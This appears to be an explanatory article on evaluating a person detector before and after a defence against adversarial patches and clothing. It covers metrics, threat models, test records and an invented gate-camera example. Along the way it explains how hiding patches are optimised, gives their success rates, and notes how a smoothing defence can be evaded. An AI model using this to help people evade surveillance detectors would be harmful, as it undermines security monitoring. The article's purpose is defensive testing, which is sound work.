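# Re-testing a detector after a defensive change and deciding whether to adopt the change

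## What is measured before and after a countermeasure

An object detector is a model that finds objects of given classes in an image, such as people or cars, and marks each one with a rectangular box and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras and self-driving cars depend on such models. An attacker can use a printed pattern to stop many of them from drawing a box around the person wearing it, even though that person is plainly visible in the image. Countermeasures include retraining the detector and blanking out suspicious parts of the image. Adding a countermeasure creates a new detector, so before deciding whether to switch, the operator needs to know how it compares with the old one on the same scenes, both under attack and in normal use.

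### How a detector turns an image into boxes

A detector usually starts from many more candidate boxes than there are objects in the picture. For each candidate it computes a position and size, a probability for every class and, in many designs, an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) splits the training error accordingly into localization, classification and objectness. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family locate and classify objects in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. Many detectors then remove redundant boxes around the same object.

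Commercial cameras produce the same kind of output. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read license plates for US police forces. Hackers copied the software from one of these cameras and gave it to journalists. *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that the software detects people, vehicles, plates and bicycles. For each person, it records a location in the image and a confidence score, according to The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026).

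A system acts only on boxes whose score exceeds its operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a person scored at 0.62 counts as found and a person scored at 0.41 does not, although the detector produced a box for both.

The predicted box $B_p$ also has to line up with the object. This is usually measured by its overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), with the true box $B_g$. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

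$$IoU = \frac{|B_p \cap B_g|}{|B_p \cup B_g|}$$

Suppose the true box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If the detector's box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 0.33. Evaluators commonly require an overlap of at least 0.5, so the first box counts as correct and the second does not. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, matches each true object to at most one correct box, then counts every leftover box as a false positive and every leftover object as a miss. Under this rule, the second box results in both a false positive and a miss.

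### Detection rate, false alarms and average precision

The detection rate is the share of objects present that the detector finds at the operating threshold. If it finds 8 of 10 people, the rate is 80%. Research papers usually call this recall.

A false alarm is a box on something that is not a person, such as a coat on a hook. Flock's software made a similar error with license plates when it picked out an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, partly covers false alarms. If 8 boxes are correct and 2 are false, precision is 80%. Nobody can compute a false-alarm rate in the medical sense, the share of healthy people a test reports as ill, because an image has no countable set of places where a person is absent. *HAVT-IVD* (2025), a paper on spotting idling vehicles, makes this point in its definitions. An operator can instead count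 false alarms per image or per hour of video, so that six false boxes in three hours make two per hour.

Average precision (AP) summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) ranks all boxes by confidence, then goes down the list and calculates cumulative precision and recall after each box. For a picture with four people and five boxes, the list might look like this.

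| Score | On a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The last two columns trace a curve, and AP is the area under it. The detector never draws a box around the fourth person, so the curve stops at a recall of 0.75. The area is 0.69 if the precision at each recall level is taken as the highest precision at that level or any higher one. The 11-point version described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) averages the precision at recalls of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and gives 0.68. If the evaluator changed conventions between the two tests, this small difference would look like an effect of the countermeasure. AP@0.5 is AP with a required overlap of at least half.

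An attack can lower the detection rate without changing AP. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the table finds three of the four people. If an attack halves all five scores, the order of the boxes stays the same, so AP stays at 0.69, but no box clears the threshold and the detection rate falls to zero. (This assumes that the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, which some programs discard first.) For a camera that either raises an alert or doesn't, the detection rate at the operating threshold is the figure that matters. AP is still worth computing because most published comparisons use it.

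The attack success rate is the share of attacked images in which the attack achieves its aim. For example, if a patterned shirt is meant to hide its wearer from the detector, and the detector draws no valid box on that person in seven of ten photographs, the rate is 70%.

### Patches, clothing and a wrapped Toyota

An adversarial patch is an image that a computer program has optimised to make a detector fail. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write the search for such a patch $\delta$ as

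$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{A}(x,\delta,t)),\,y)\right] + \lambda L_{tv}(\delta)$$

The program pastes ($\mathcal{A}$) the patch onto people in many training images $x$, at varying rotations and scales $t$, and runs the detector $f$ on the results. The term $\mathcal{L}$ compares the output with the true label $y$; for a hiding patch, it is typically the confidence the detector still assigns to the person. The program repeatedly alters the patch to lower that confidence. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, favours smooth patches. Because the program averages over many images, a single printed patch can also work on people and backgrounds outside the training set.

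In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven presented a colourful patch that hid a person from a detector when hung around the neck (World Economic Forum, 2019). Later groups printed patches on T-shirts, then tiled the pattern over the whole garment so that it worked from every side, and then made it look like natural camouflage. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces this line of work. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that enlarging a patch could be enough to make published defences fail. One set of clothes achieved an attack success rate of 96.06% against an undefended Faster R-CNN in physical tests, and more than 64.84% against nine defended models.

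All of these are hiding attacks, in which a person is present but the detector reports nobody. An appearing attack makes the detector report a person who isn't there, for instance by using a poster on a wall. The two need different measurements because a hiding attack lowers the detection rate, while an appearing attack raises the number of false alarms. A countermeasure may help against only one of them. Winter and colleagues list further outcomes, such as a wrong class label or a displaced box, which matter less for a camera that only has to detect people.

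Since August 2026, operators of ordinary cameras have had a concrete reason to consider hiding attacks. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas that month, the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris, wrapped in a pattern from his noRecognition project, driven past a Flock camera. The camera kept recording, but Swearingen said the software did not recognise the car as a car. TechSpot reported that the project also sells T-shirts and hoodies through a crowdfunding campaign. The campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, so some of these patterns will presumably appear in front of cameras that detect people.

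The demonstration established rather little. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that it was a single test and that the video was not yet out. Carscoops (2026) later reported that in the video, the camera recognised the unwrapped car with over 90% confidence, still detected it with its body wrapped, and failed to trigger only once the wrap covered the windows too. The project's published scores come instead from digital tests with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, and the best result against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%. Volný's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* adds that there was no independent audit and that the project admits it has no single pattern that fools all eleven of its target models.

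The thresholds do not match either. Swearingen puts Flock's at 75%, while the project's own clothing tests use 0.25, so an object scored at 0.5 would count as a detection only in the clothing tests. Data from one car on one camera also cannot provide a detection rate for people, let alone for people in front of a detector with a countermeasure.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warned buyers of such clothing that even a tested design may stop working when the recognition software is updated. The operator likewise cannot be sure whether a new version will defeat the pattern. Swearingen is keeping the strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot quickly build defences against them.

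### What a countermeasure changes

The most direct countermeasures use a second model to find anything in the image that looks like a patch and blank it out before the detector runs. Other methods filter out traits that patches tend to have. Zmask, for example, suppresses features inside the network with abnormally strong activation, while an older method, LGS, smooths image regions where pixel values vary sharply. A third approach, purification, uses a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like to locate regions that don't fit and, in some versions, repaint them.

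Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image, by training it on correctly labelled attacked images. Winter and colleagues got the most robust detectors by training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, though they worked with digital perturbations, not patches. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but the proof holds only under strict assumptions, such as those about the number and size of patches in a scene.

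Several of these methods add a component in front of the detector, but how well that component finds patches is a poor guide to how well the defence works, as Zheng and colleagues found when they compared eleven defences. NAPGuard, a patch finder, located patches most accurately, yet the attack success rate was lowest with NutNet, a generative method with only average accuracy at locating them. Another defence, PAD, found and removed patches in physical tests but also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused the detector to make errors. Tests therefore need to measure how well the whole changed pipeline finds people, on scenes with and without an attack.

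### The four measurements

That makes four results, each by the same metric on the same scenes.

| | Clean scenes | Same scenes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | $C_0$ | $A_0$ |
| Changed detector | $C_1$ | $A_1$ |

The detection drop is a detector's clean result minus its result under attack, so for the original detector it is $C_0 - A_0$. The residual drop is $C_0 - A_1$: the original detector's clean result minus the changed detector's result under attack. The narrowing is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

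$$(C_0 - A_0) - (C_0 - A_1) = A_1 - A_0$$

The residual drop compares the changed detector's rate under attack with the original detector's rate on clean scenes. The changed detector's own drop, $C_1 - A_1$, can mislead because a countermeasure can shrink it by making the detector worse on clean scenes. Suppose a countermeasure cuts the clean detection rate from 90% to 65% and brings the rate under attack to 55%. The changed detector's own drop is only 10 points, while the residual drop is 35 points. The residual drop better describes how much detection the operator still loses under attack, compared with clean scenes before the change.

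The clean result cancels out of the narrowing, so the narrowing is easy to calculate from published tables but of limited use to an operator. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the detector YOLOv3 had an average AP@0.5 of 28.4 under hiding attacks without a defence and 88.5 with NAPGuard in front of it, a narrowing of 60.1 points. Those two scores do not show how large the remaining gap is, which depends on $C_0$, or whether the defence harms ordinary operation, which depends on $C_1$.

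In an invented example, a camera covers the gate of an industrial site, and its operator has recorded 40 scenes, each with a fixed place, group of people, camera, light and distance. Together the scenes contain 400 person appearances. The operator stages each scene twice, once with the people in ordinary clothes and once with them in shirts that have an adversarial pattern. The original detector finds 380 of the 400 appearances (95%) in the clean scenes and 180 (45%) under attack, so the detection drop is 50 percentage points.

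If each appearance counts as a separate trial, the attack success rate is 55%, because the detector misses 220 appearances. This is 5 points higher than the drop because the detector already misses 5% of appearances without an attack.

| Invented gate camera | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 380 of 400 (95%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Changed detector | to be measured | to be measured |

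The lower right cell would stay at 45%, a residual drop of 50 points, if the countermeasure had no effect on the attack, and would rise to 95%, with no residual drop, if it fully undid the attack. The real result will most likely fall between the two, and the operator will then have to decide whether to put the changed detector into service at the gate or keep the original there while verifying the change further. That decision depends on how large a residual drop the operator had agreed, before the re-test, to tolerate, and on whether the improvement holds against an attacker who learns of the countermeasure and prints a new shirt.

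## Fixing the scenes, threat conditions and criteria in advance

The operator of the gate camera has results for the original detector and will test the changed one some weeks later. If the second results are better, the countermeasure is only one possible reason. The light may have been stronger that day, people may have stood further from the camera, or someone may have updated the software that resizes the images. The operator can rule out most of these other reasons by writing down the conditions before the re-test and keeping to them. A written plan also stops anyone from picking the most flattering threshold or subset of scenes after seeing the results.

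### How much small changes in a scene matter

In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) tested patches optimised to hide vases from the detector YOLOv2. They put a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas and attached four two-inch paper squares to the sheet, three carrying patches and one plain white. They varied the vase's distance from the sheet, its position relative to the patch and the type of light bulb, which gave 20 conditions, and ran the detector on 500 frames in each. They fixed the camera's exposure, focus and white balance, and did not touch the patch when they switched bulbs.

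The detector never found the vase under a halogen bulb when the vase was ten inches behind the sheet and one of the patches was slightly to one side. Under an LED bulb, with the same patch in the same place, it found the vase in all 500 frames. The detector was also erratic without any patch. At one inch under the LED bulb, it missed the vase in every frame, then found it 500 times once the plain white square was in front of it.

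To summarise a patch $P$, the researchers averaged the detection drop over the set of conditions $E$:

$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

Here $f_{\emptyset,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ are the numbers of detections without and with the patch in condition $e$, and $n$ is the number of frames. The best patch scored 0.536. The white square scored 0.241, higher than the 0.135 scored by one of the three optimised patches, so part of what looks like an adversarial effect can come from just covering the object. The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to people at a gate, because the experiment used one vase and an old detector, and the patch covered most of the vase at longer distances. The experiment is still a good reason to control the lighting.

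The physical tests by Zheng and colleagues are closer to the gate camera's situation. They used an iPhone 16 Pro to take 540 frames of 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90° to 90°. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, with AP scores 30–50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The estimates of each factor's effect are rough, because 18 frames per patch are too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

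An effect of this kind could easily be mistaken for a successful countermeasure. Suppose that half of the gate camera's 400 attacked appearances are 4 metres away and half are 10 metres away, and that the original detector finds 60 of the near ones (30%) and 120 of the far ones (60%). That makes the 180 of 400, or 45%, from the first test. If three quarters of the appearances in the re-test were at 10 metres, the same detector would find 52.5%. The operator would see the gap narrow by 7.5 points without having changed the detector.

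### The test record

The operator therefore writes a test record, with enough detail that someone else could repeat the test.

| Item | Entry for the invented gate camera |
|---|---|
| Scenes | 40 numbered scenes, 20 at 4 m and 20 at 10 m, half by day and half under floodlights; who appears, where they stand, which way they face |
| Camera | Model, firmware, height and lens; fixed exposure, focus and white balance |
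| Image processing | File format, image size, resizing method, numerical precision, which frames count |
| Attack material | Shirts with a 40 × 50 cm pattern on chest and back; pattern file, printer, fabric |
| Attacker | Wants no valid box on the wearer; has full access to the detector in use; can spend 200 hours on one graphics processor |
| Detectors | Exact versions of both, all settings of the countermeasure, random seeds |
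| Scoring | Required overlap, threshold rule, version of the scoring program |
| Acceptance limits | Largest tolerable residual drop, clean loss, false-alarm rate and delay |

Differences in image processing are easy to overlook because their effects are invisible to the eye. *SysNoise* (2023) measured what happens when a detector runs on slightly different software from that used in training. For a Faster R-CNN with a mean AP of 37.36, changing the resizing method lowered the score by up to 3.15 points. Changing whether the calculation of box coordinates adds one pixel lowered it by 2.39 points. All the tested differences together lowered it by 10.67 points, without any attack or retraining. Switching the program that decodes image files made almost no difference. A countermeasure often comes with its own software, so the operator should check that both detectors receive images prepared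 in the same way, unless the preparation is part of the countermeasure.

The people in the scenes matter too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* filmed two actors between 178 and 188 cm tall turning in circles, then took evenly spaced frames from the video. This covers all viewing angles, but two people of similar height can't represent everyone who walks through a gate. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) controlled conditions more tightly, using life-sized cardboard cut-outs under controlled laboratory lighting and showing the patches on a digital screen. Cut-outs hold still, which makes a scene easier to repeat, but they don't crease a shirt as a walking person does.

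Some countermeasures involve chance. The defence DIFFender, for instance, uses a generative model that starts from random noise, so it can treat the same frame differently on two runs. For such a countermeasure, the operator has to record the random seeds and run the test with several of them, because a single lucky seed could otherwise decide the result.

The scoring program can also change a result. In one of Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's conditions, YOLOv2 detected the vase 955 times in 500 frames because it drew separate boxes around the upper and lower parts. A program that counts boxes would give a detection rate of 191%, while one that allows each object a single match would give at most 100%, and possibly much less if a box around half the vase overlaps too little with the true box.

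The record needs to include both the finished attack and how it was made. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) is a helpful model. It describes a test in which researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO hid military vehicles from a detector by adding a faint pattern to the whole image. The paper states the largest change allowed to any pixel (8 out of 255 brightness levels), the number of passes over the training images (24) and how often the videos were sampled. The researchers also tested random noise of the same strength and a shuffled version of their pattern, to check that the pattern itself caused the misses. The gate operator could run a similar check by staging a few scenes a third time, with scrambled patterns on the shirts.

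### Three meanings of "the same threat"

The record also has to define the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a claim about a defence is falsifiable only if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The claim "The changed detector resists adversarial shirts" is too vague to test, since someone could dismiss any shirt that evades detection as unfair. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that attack success rates are not comparable across different threat models or goals.

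Even with a threat model, an operator who promises to test "under the same threat" could mean the same attack material, the same attack method or the same attacker capability.

Keeping the material the same means dressing people in the shirts that fooled the original detector. If everything else in the record also stays the same and the changed detector finds more of the wearers, the countermeasure is almost certainly the reason. The operator learns whether the change helps against existing shirts, but not whether it helps against shirts that someone designs after hearing of the countermeasure. Prints fade and fabric stretches, so it makes sense to photograph the shirts before each session and keep spares from the same print run.

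Keeping the method the same means running the program that produced the original pattern against the changed detector and printing the result. If the new shirts fail, the old method no longer works as it stands. This is weaker evidence for the defensive change than it might seem, because a small alteration to the method could be enough to make it work again. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that an attacker can get past the smoothing defence LGS by having the program produce a smoother patch.

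"The same budget" is also ambiguous when the countermeasure makes the detector slower. One defence in the tests by Zheng and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per image, and another needed 71 milliseconds. An attack that requires 10,000 runs of the whole pipeline would take about three and a half days against the slow defence and 12 minutes against the fast one. With a fixed number of runs, an attacker could attack both equally thoroughly, but a one-day limit would cut short the attack on the slow defence. The gate operator's record gives the budget in hours of computing because that is closer to what a real attacker pays for.

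Keeping the attacker's capability the same means fixing what they know, what they control and what resources they have, while leaving the choice of method open. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly divides capability into knowledge, constraints and computational effort. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge, which Winter and colleagues define for detectors. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the output.

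The attacker in the re-test has to know as much about the changed detector as the attacker in the first test knew about the original. If the first attacker had full access, the second needs full access too, including to the countermeasure. Testers sometimes give the attacker only the detector and keep the component in front of it secret. The attacker then knows less than before, and some of the apparent improvement comes from the secrecy. That secrecy may not last, since hackers have already copied the software from one of Flock's cameras.

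A re-test needs both the old shirts and new shirts from an attacker of the same capability. Suppose the operator tested only new shirts, and the changed detector found 45% of the wearers, the same share as the original detector found in the first test. The countermeasure might have had no effect, or it might have stopped the old shirts completely while the new ones got around it. The operator couldn't tell which, because both the detector and the attack had changed. If the operator tested only the old shirts, they wouldn't know how long the improvement might last. Rerunning the old method is optional, but it can help developers catch an obviously weak countermeasure early with little effort.

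An attacker of the same capability can also reuse an old shirt. If the newly designed shirts hide fewer people than the old ones do, the testers have not searched hard enough, and the old shirts give a better estimate of what this attacker can achieve.

### The same threshold or the same false-alarm rate

The test can also change even when the written criteria stay the same. Evaluations commonly fix the operating threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes, but the same score does not mean the same thing in every detector. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) calculated the best threshold for each object class and found that the values clustered around 0.3 for the detector SSD-512 and around 0.7 for Faster R-CNN.

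A countermeasure can shift the scores too. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained counterparts and found the former less confident. These models classified whole images, so detectors may behave differently, but an operator should allow for a shift. The invented scores below show the effect a shift can have.

| Box on | Original detector | Changed detector |
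|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Person B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Person C | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Person D | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Person E | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Coat on a hook | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Traffic cone | 0.30 | 0.22 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original detector finds four of the five people and raises one false alarm, on the coat. The changed detector finds three people and raises no false alarms, so the countermeasure seems to have lowered detection by 20 percentage points. If the operator lowers the changed detector's threshold to 0.35, it finds all five people and raises one false alarm, like the original. The countermeasure now seems to have raised detection by 20 percentage points, although the changed detector's boxes and scores are the same as before.

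The right comparison depends on how the changed detector will run. If the supplier has fixed the threshold, or other software at the site relies on the scores, the operator should compare both detectors at the same threshold, because that is how the changed detector will run in service. If the operator can set the threshold at installation, comparing them at the same false-alarm rate makes more sense, since the practical limit is usually how many false alarms the guards have time to check. At the gate, the supplier delivers both detectors with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The operator therefore tests both at 0.5, counts false alarms separately, and adds a comparison at matched false-alarm rates to see whether to ask the supplier for a different setting.

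To match the rates, the operator should choose the threshold on separate clean footage and keep it fixed, including for the attacked scenes. A guard doesn't know when an attack is under way, so nobody would adjust the threshold for it. For example, *TRUE-Colon* (2026) compared four detectors of bowel polyps. A shared threshold of 0.2 put one detector at a disadvantage because that detector produced many false alarms at low thresholds, so the study also set a separate threshold for each model, at a false-positive rate of about 4–5%. It advised against fitting thresholds to the test data because this makes results look better than they are.

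The separate footage should cover the gate's usual range of light and weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that two studies tuned thresholds once and reused them in changed conditions, where neither could guarantee a miss rate.

The operator must also decide in advance how to weigh missed people against false alarms. The UK Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes a government scheme for testing software that raises alarms from security video. It rated each system by combining its recall $r$ and precision $p$ into one figure:

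$$F_1 = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,r\,p}{r+\alpha p}$$

A larger weight $\alpha$ makes recall count more. The Home Office set a higher $\alpha$ for systems that only trigger a recording for later analysis than for systems that alert a guard immediately, because false alarms matter less in a recording. Suppose system A has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, and system B has a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.9. System B wins by 0.79 to 0.72 with $\alpha = 1$, but system A wins by 0.83 to 0.73 with $\alpha = 5$. Someone who could choose $\alpha$ after the test could therefore decide which system wins.

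The guide also specifies how to count alarms. A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise the alarm, and any later alarm counted as false. A burst of false alarms counted at most once every five seconds. A gate operator could use these rules almost unchanged.

### Recorded footage, staged scenes and simulation

The simplest way to test both detectors on the same scenes is to use the same recordings, so that differences in light or posture can't explain a difference in the results. But a recording contains only the shirts people wore during filming, so it works for the old attack material but not for a new design.

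Pasting a new pattern into old footage by computer is often misleading. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to objects such as road signs and laptops in seven real scenes and compared the results with pasted patches seen from the same camera positions. Overall success rates were similar, at 51.72% for pasted patches and 45.26% for real ones, but from less than a metre away and at angles of more than 45°, they were 59.85% and 0.19%. The pasted patches kept details that a real patch loses when a camera sees it from the side.

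Errors in the other direction are just as possible for a particular design. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), one arrangement of patches worked best in digital tests and a different one generally worked best once printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that digitally optimised patches barely affected two detectors once printed. Average confidence was 0.88 for YOLOv3 and 0.93 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 without patches. A countermeasure tested against such prints would appear very effective, even though the prints hardly worked without it.

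New shirts therefore call for staged scenes with real people, but a staged scene never repeats exactly. *PADetBench* (2024) argues that a strictly fair comparison of physical attacks is impossible in the real world because nobody can take two identical pictures. It instead rendered the same scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with clean objects, with random noise on the objects and with 20 published attack patterns. For each attack, it generated 7,200 images covering every combination of 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera elevations, 8 directions, 5 distances and 3 locations. It tested 48 detectors.

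Simulation solves the problem of alignment, but it may not be realistic. In *PADetBench*, most attacks on person detectors had success rates below 20%, and the results differed from those in the original papers. *PADetBench* attributes the difference to its newer detectors and more demanding conditions. Imperfect simulation of printed fabric could also cause it, and the simulated results alone can't rule that out.

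Yuan and Zhang's own method is a compromise that reconstructs a real place from photographs as a three-dimensional model and attaches the patch to a surface inside it. Attacks in these reconstructions succeeded in 45.96% of cases, close to the 45.26% for real patches. The agreement was worse beyond three metres, where attacks with patches seen nearly head-on succeeded in 42.17% of cases in the reconstructions and 24.70% with real patches. The gate camera works in that range, and the comparison used an image classifier instead of a detector, so the operator shouldn't rely on this method for final results. It could still help to find the distances and angles at which staged tests are most worthwhile.

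For the gate, this suggests using the existing recordings for the old shirts and new staged scenes for new shirts.

### Running the original detector again

The operator should run both the original and the changed detector, even though it would save time to test only the changed one and compare it with the old figures for the original. On the existing recordings, the original detector ought to find the same 380 clean and 180 attacked appearances as before. If it doesn't, something in the software or the scoring has changed, and the operator can look for it before drawing conclusions about the countermeasure.

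Running both detectors in the same session matters even more in staged scenes. Suppose the operator stages the old shirts again and the original detector now finds 200 of 400 wearers instead of 180. The extra 20 may be due to the weather, worn fabric or people walking differently, but an operator who compared the new detector's result with the old figure would attribute all of them to the countermeasure. The operator can easily avoid this by saving the camera frames and feeding each one to both detectors, so that both are tested under the same conditions even if these differ from last time.

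### Scenes that the developers have not seen

The people who build the countermeasure should not see all of the test material. If they adjust their settings until the detector does well on the operator's 40 scenes, the detector may be tuned to that gate on those days.

The Home Office scheme split its footage into three equivalent sets of about 24 hours each for most kinds of event. Manufacturers received one set for developing their software and another for checking it. The Home Office kept the third set private for the official evaluation. It also kept the pass marks secret so that nobody could tune a system to only just meet them. The government stopped distributing the footage at the end of November 2014, according to its page on the scheme, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, but a commercial tester continued the evaluations.

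Adversarial patch patterns need the same protection as the scenes. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on a large collection of patches and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar types. Adyolo, a defence that learns to recognise patches, reached an AP of 71–79 on five types from its training data, but only 22 and 38 on two types left out of training. NAPGuard fell less, from 85–86 to 73 and 71. A test with familiar patches alone would have understated the gap between the two defences, which was about 7 to 14 points on those types and at least 33 on the unfamiliar ones.

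The gate operator therefore keeps all 40 scenes and the shirt pattern to itself and gives the supplier other footage from the same camera, with different patterns on the shirts. The test record lists what the supplier received. If the countermeasure fails and the supplier asks for the failed scenes to improve it, the operator can hand them over but will then need new scenes to test the next version.

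## Running both detectors and calculating how far the drop has narrowed

The footage with the old shirts already exists, so the gate operator can run both detectors on it straight away. Each detector processes the clean scenes and the attacked scenes, which makes four runs. Both read the same saved frames, so the order makes no difference to the results, but a sensible order can save work. (Some countermeasures compare each frame with earlier ones, so the operator should restart the software before every run.)

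The original detector runs first. If it doesn't find the same 380 clean and 180 attacked appearances as before, there is no point in running the changed detector until someone finds out why. The changed detector then processes the clean scenes. If it loses more detection there than the operator agreed to tolerate, it has failed, and the operator can return it to the supplier without testing it under attack. If it passes, it processes the attacked scenes with the same settings. If the supplier adjusts a setting between these two runs, the result is a different detector, and both runs have to start again.

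For each appearance, the operator should save the best box's score and overlap as well as whether the box counted. The operator can then recalculate the results at another threshold and see which people the changed detector newly detects and which it no longer detects.

In the staged sessions with new shirts, the order of filming matters. If everyone walked past in ordinary clothes at noon and in patterned shirts at dusk, the fading light would add to the measured drop. It is better to film each group in both outfits, one right after the other, and to alternate which outfit comes first.

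### The gate camera's results

In the invented example, the changed detector finds 372 of the 400 appearances (93%) in the clean scenes and 340 (85%) with the old shirts.

| Quantity | Formula | Gate camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector's drop | $C_0 - A_0$ | 95 − 45 = 50 points |
| Changed detector's own drop | $C_1 - A_1$ | 93 − 85 = 8 points |
| Clean loss | $C_0 - C_1$ | 95 − 93 = 2 points |
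| Residual drop | $C_0 - A_1$ | 95 − 85 = 10 points |
| Narrowing | $A_1 - A_0$ | 85 − 45 = 40 points |
| Share of the drop closed | $(A_1 - A_0)/(C_0 - A_0)$ | 40 / 50 = 80% |

The 40-point narrowing means the changed detector finds 160 more of the 400 wearers. The attack success rate falls by the same amount, from 55% to 15%.

The share closed expresses the narrowing as a fraction of the original drop. Research on language models uses the same fraction when developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. It measures how far the strong model gets from the weak model's level towards the level it would have reached with correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits this measure, the "performance gap recovered", to Burns and colleagues (2023). *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that it is invalid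 if the weak model already does better than the strong model trained on correct answers.

The share closed means nothing if the attack doesn't lower detection, and very little if it hardly does. Suppose a badly printed shirt lowers the original detector's detection rate by only 2 points, or 8 appearances out of 400. A changed detector that finds the wearer in 4 more appearances has closed half of the drop, but that could easily be luck. The operator also can't tell from the share alone how much detection is still missing. Closing 80% of a 50-point drop leaves 10 points, while closing 80% of a 90-point drop leaves 18.

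*ODDR* (2023), which describes a defence that looks for statistical outliers in an image, instead uses a "recovery rate", the share of successful attacks that the defence undoes. At the gate, the original detector finds 180 wearers and misses 220. If the changed detector finds 160 of those 220 and still finds everyone the original found, the recovery rate is 73%. If it finds 180 of the 220 but misses 20 people that the original found, the recovery rate is 82%, although it finds 340 wearers in both cases. The recovery rate leaves out people whom only the original detector found, so it is a poor basis for choosing between the detectors.

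### Which clean result to use as the baseline

A countermeasure that lowers the clean result also shrinks the changed detector's own drop, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate. At the gate, the own drop is 42 points smaller than the original detector's drop, while the narrowing is only 40 points. The extra 2 points are the detection that the changed detector has lost on clean scenes. This is true in general:

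$$(C_0 - A_0) - (C_1 - A_1) = (A_1 - A_0) + (C_0 - C_1)$$

The left side is the amount by which the detector's own drop shrinks. The right side is the narrowing plus the clean loss, so every point that a countermeasure loses on clean scenes counts in its favour. Replacing $C_0$ with $C_1$ in the denominator of the share closed causes the same problem. The gate camera's share then rises from 80% to 83% because the changed detector is slightly worse in normal use.

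A countermeasure can look helpful while making the detector worse in both conditions. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), a method called Universal Defense Frame lowered a detector's mean AP from 0.46 to 0.43 on clean images and from 0.22 to 0.20 under attack. The drop under attack therefore shrank from 0.24 to 0.23, a difference small enough to come from rounding, and the results show no sign of a benefit. *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (2026) describes the same problem in a setting where several parties train a model together and some of them sabotage it. Some defences in that setting may look stable under attack only because they perform poorly without one.

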